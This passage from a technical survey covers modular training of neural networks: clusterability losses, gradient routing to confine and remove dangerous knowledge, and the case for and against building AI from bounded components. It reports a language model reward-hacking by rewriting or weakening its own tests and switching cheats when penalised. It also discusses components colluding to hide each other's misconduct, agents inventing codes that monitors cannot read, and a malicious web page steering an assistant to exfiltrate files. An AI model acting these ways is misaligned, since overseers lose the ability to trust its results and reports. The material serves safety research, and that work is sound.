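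$C$ can be high even when many weak links remain between clusters. With four equal clusters, where every weight is 1 within a cluster and 0.1 between clusters, $C$ is 0.97, but about 23% of the total absolute weight lies between clusters. Ablation is therefore a better test. In the photograph classifier, Golechha and colleagues found one cluster that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for deer. The evidence for necessity is more convincing, because they tested sufficiency by running a cluster alone and measuring how many deer it labelled as deer, and a cluster that labelled every image as deer would pass that test.

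They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to form four clusters in parts of its MLP blocks. They left one cluster on at a time and checked whether the model still made the predictions it had got right with all four. For about 1% of the samples, no single cluster was enough, compared with about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. But for most samples only one or two clusters failed, so at least two could each produce the right prediction alone. Such clusters may be easy to remove, but they seem more redundant than specialised. Alternatively, the predictions may have depended mostly on the rest of the model.

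The researchers saw no loss of performance on the tasks they tried. However, their analysis shows that dividing a layer into small clusters reduces its capacity. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for features grows exponentially with the size of a layer, so several small clusters have far fewer in total than one large layer. This reduction might matter more on harder tasks.

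### Choosing which weights learn from which data

All the methods so far leave training to decide what each component does. Gradient routing lets the designer decide. Backpropagation works out how the loss depends on each internal value $v$ by passing derivatives backwards from the values $u$ that the network computes from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each step by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

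$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If $\alpha = 1$ everywhere, this is ordinary backpropagation. If $\alpha = 0$ on some path, the example cannot change earlier weights through that path. The forward pass is unchanged, so every part of the network still contributes to every answer.

In a simple test, the researchers trained an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. A second decoder that saw only the last 16 could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The loss also included an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers to encourage the two halves to specialise, so a penalty on activity can work alongside routing.

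Their reinforcement-learning experiment used a five-by-five grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but only some episodes had a label showing which goal it had reached. The policy contained two expert networks and a third that set how much each contributed. When a label was available, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the third network learned to select that expert. Without a label, the whole policy learned as usual. After training, they steered the agent with the diamond expert alone.

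With labels available at 5% of the goals, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. Penalising labelled visits to the ghost worked badly because the agent could see when a label would be available. It learned to avoid the ghost in those cases and to visit a nearby ghost in others. Routing avoided this problem because the label determined which expert learned and did not affect the agent's reward.

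The two experts were separate in function, at least to the extent that one could act sensibly without the other. They probably still shared a lot of information, as in design A for the key-fetching agent, because both received the full state of the grid and had to learn to move around it.

### Routing in language models

Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine knowledge of viruses to a few neurons in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Removing the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts relevant to biological weapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model had come to rely on those neurons. Brief further training on web text repaired most of this damage. Even after the model was then retrained on two of the biology texts, its loss on biology was still 0.18 higher than before the removal, while its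 loss on web text was only 0.03 higher.

The effect was just as clear on biology text with the 20 routed tokens left out. The researchers call this absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful from labelled examples, they also help with similar unlabelled ones, which reduces the pressure on other neurons to learn the same thing. The labels can therefore be incomplete, but the chosen neurons must stay active on unlabelled data, so other functions can come to depend on them.

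Later methods try to prevent that dependence during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) blocks updates to the general weights on examples of the unwanted knowledge. On examples of the knowledge to keep, it sets the removable weights to zero, so the general weights are trained to work without them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does something similar in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Hazardous texts can change only the removable experts and the routers that assign tokens, and general texts never use the removable ones. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) reduces the need for labels by grouping the training texts automatically and giving each group its own block of weights, though an automatic group may not match the function an engineer wants to remove.

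Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models with several removable modules, each for a different category of dangerous knowledge. A developer could switch on the virology module for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a single model behaved roughly like several separate models, each trained without one category of data. AE Studio, the company where most of the researchers work, describes the results as preliminary.

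In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and earned a reward if its solution passed a test that it also wrote out. It could cheat by replacing the test with a trivial one, and a monitor detected only that kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised the detected cheats, the model switched to another kind, deleting a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts.

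To route the gradients, they added two sets of neurons, one removable and one permanent. Attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the removable set, while other attempts changed both. Training also included a separate programming task in which cheating was impossible and only the permanent set was active. Before the removable set was taken out, the model cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and in a version of the task without opportunities to cheat, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Adding and removing the same neurons without routing left the cheating rate at about 22%, so the routing mattered.

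The table below compares these methods with the distance-based penalty on agents and with wholly separate networks. "Scale" is the largest test discussed here of the method or a closely related one.

| Method | What is controlled | What must be known beforehand | Dependence measured | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based weight penalty (Soligo and colleagues) | Strength and length of connections | Penalty strength | Wiring, activity groups, effects of ablation | Return 0.8% to 12.5% lower when modules appeared | Small grid and Pong agents |
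| DeCov | Covariance of hidden units | Layer and penalty strength | Covariance | Tuning for each dataset, little gain on large tasks | ImageNet classifiers |
| Negative correlation learning | Errors of ensemble members | Correct answers, strength of the reward | Disagreement between outputs | Joint training, members can be worse alone | Ensembles of large image classifiers (similar losses) |
| Clusterability loss | Share of squared weights inside clusters | Number and size of clusters | Wiring, effects of ablation | Less room for features | GPT-2 small |
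| Gradient routing | Which data change which weights | Some labels and a region for each function | Effects of ablation | Extra neurons and training, possible damage to other skills | 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, 32 billion with supervised training |
| Separate networks | All weights and internal connections | How to divide the task | Correlation of errors | A full training run for each network | Large commercial language models |

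Gradient routing has the best evidence for functional separation at a useful scale, but it works only when someone can name the function and label some examples of it. The main attraction of a weight penalty is still that it requires neither. Completely separate networks share no connections and can have separate training signals, but their errors may still be strongly correlated.

### The case for building AI systems from separable components

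The same methods matter when a developer is choosing between building one general AI system and combining many components with narrow jobs. Eric Drexler, who called the second approach Comprehensive AI Services, argued that a collection of limited services could do the work of a general system while making many of its risks easier to manage. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, extends the idea to components that are themselves agents, each with deliberate limits on what it can see, do and compute.

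The best argument for modular AI systems is that they make assurance easier. Nobody can test a general system in every situation it might face, but engineers can write a contract that specifies a narrow component's inputs, outputs, tools and data, and then test the component against it. For example, a company's AI assistant is dangerous if it can read both private files and untrusted web pages and can also send messages outside the company, because a malicious page could instruct it to send out the files. If these powers are divided among three components, the page's instructions have to pass through interfaces that engineers can restrict and monitor. If something goes wrong, logs can help engineers find the faulty component, which they can repair without changing the others. They can also retrain one component without affecting the skills of the rest.

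Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system will usually have less general ability for the same amount of computation, and that coordination adds overhead. They do not recommend it for every task. One general model may be better when a long chain of reasoning needs everything in a single context.

This argument requires a bounded component to lack particular abilities, and simple weights do not ensure that. A weight penalty limits total complexity, but training determines which abilities are lost, and the dangerous skill need not be the first to go. Developers usually prune or compress a model to save resources while keeping its abilities. Hyland and colleagues also ask whether an agent with less of one resource might compensate with another.

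### Shared information and shared mistakes

Critics point out that many components need the same information. Both parts of the key-fetching agent must know which key to fetch, and a system for designing vaccines needs much of the biology that someone could use to make a weapon. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled and acknowledge that removing one may unavoidably harm another. They hope routing can at least isolate a smaller set of dangerous skills than filtering the training data would.

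Hyland and colleagues reply that designers can divide authority even when they cannot divide knowledge. One component might plan an experiment, a second approve it and a third have access to the laboratory. The planner could not then act alone, though it would keep its knowledge. A weight penalty could partly help by discouraging unnecessary links, and the weighted-activity penalty of Qian and colleagues confined a necessary interaction to one layer, but no penalty can remove information that the task requires without harming performance.

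Another objection is that components may behave alike, especially if they are copies of one model. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction $p$ of faults, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. Both miss the same fault with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two agents each miss 10% of errors, both miss the same error 1% of the time when their misses are independent, but 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. Hyland and colleagues concede that the benefit of having several agents depends on independent failures, and that shared training data, shared tools and imitation can all undermine it. Using models from different developers does not ensure independence, because they still make many of the same mistakes, as the comparisons of language models showed.

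Capable components might also collude. If two systems have to report each other's misconduct, each may do better by staying silent, provided it can predict that the other will too. Both would need to gain from cooperating, but they would not need similar goals. Defenders of modular systems reply that collusion is not inevitable, because designers can restrict communication, give components opposing tasks and limit each to a short job with a fixed budget. Neither side has a general proof, and the reply is more convincing for narrow components than for very capable ones.

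Weight penalties could change how alike the components are, but would not necessarily make them less alike, as Sollich and Krogh showed with linear ensembles. A designer who wants independent checkers would do better to measure their joint errors than to assume that simpler weights will make the checkers differ.

### Interaction and the safety of the whole

Even components that share nothing at the start can influence one another once the system is running. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes that failures in a single agent tend to stay local, but connections between agents can spread or amplify them. For example, Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheating.

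The component that assigns work to the others is a particular weakness. If it has access to all the data and controls all the tools, the system becomes a single powerful agent again. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving this coordinator a narrow mandate too, checking its decisions with a second coordinator and referring critical ones to people. They also argue that messages between components are easier to monitor than activity inside a large network. This is true only while the messages mean what they appear to mean, and Hyland and colleagues consider it an open problem to stop agents from developing codes that people cannot read.

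A weight penalty could reduce interaction between modules inside one network by removing the connections between them. It has no direct effect on messages between separate models, or on competition for the next action, as in the key-fetching agent.

The last objection is that safe components can form an unsafe system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this with a formal model in which agents can send one another messages or ask to run a program. A system is unsafe if any agent ever asks to run a program from a forbidden set. In the proof, one agent never asks to run anything, and the other always stops without doing harm when it is alone. Each is therefore safe by itself, but together they are unsafe because a message from the first can lead the second to request a forbidden program. In practice, one component might write code that it cannot run, and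 another might run any code it receives.

This result rules out a general guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole, but it does not show that most combinations are unsafe. Hyland and colleagues respond that engineers must test the components, their interfaces and the complete system, and they call for a theory of how abilities combine. They also acknowledge that several limited abilities may be enough to cause harm when combined in one system. A weight penalty would help here only if it happened to remove an ability that the harmful combination needs. Otherwise, making the two agents' weights simpler or more independent would not prevent the dangerous message, since the agents in the proof need not share any weights.
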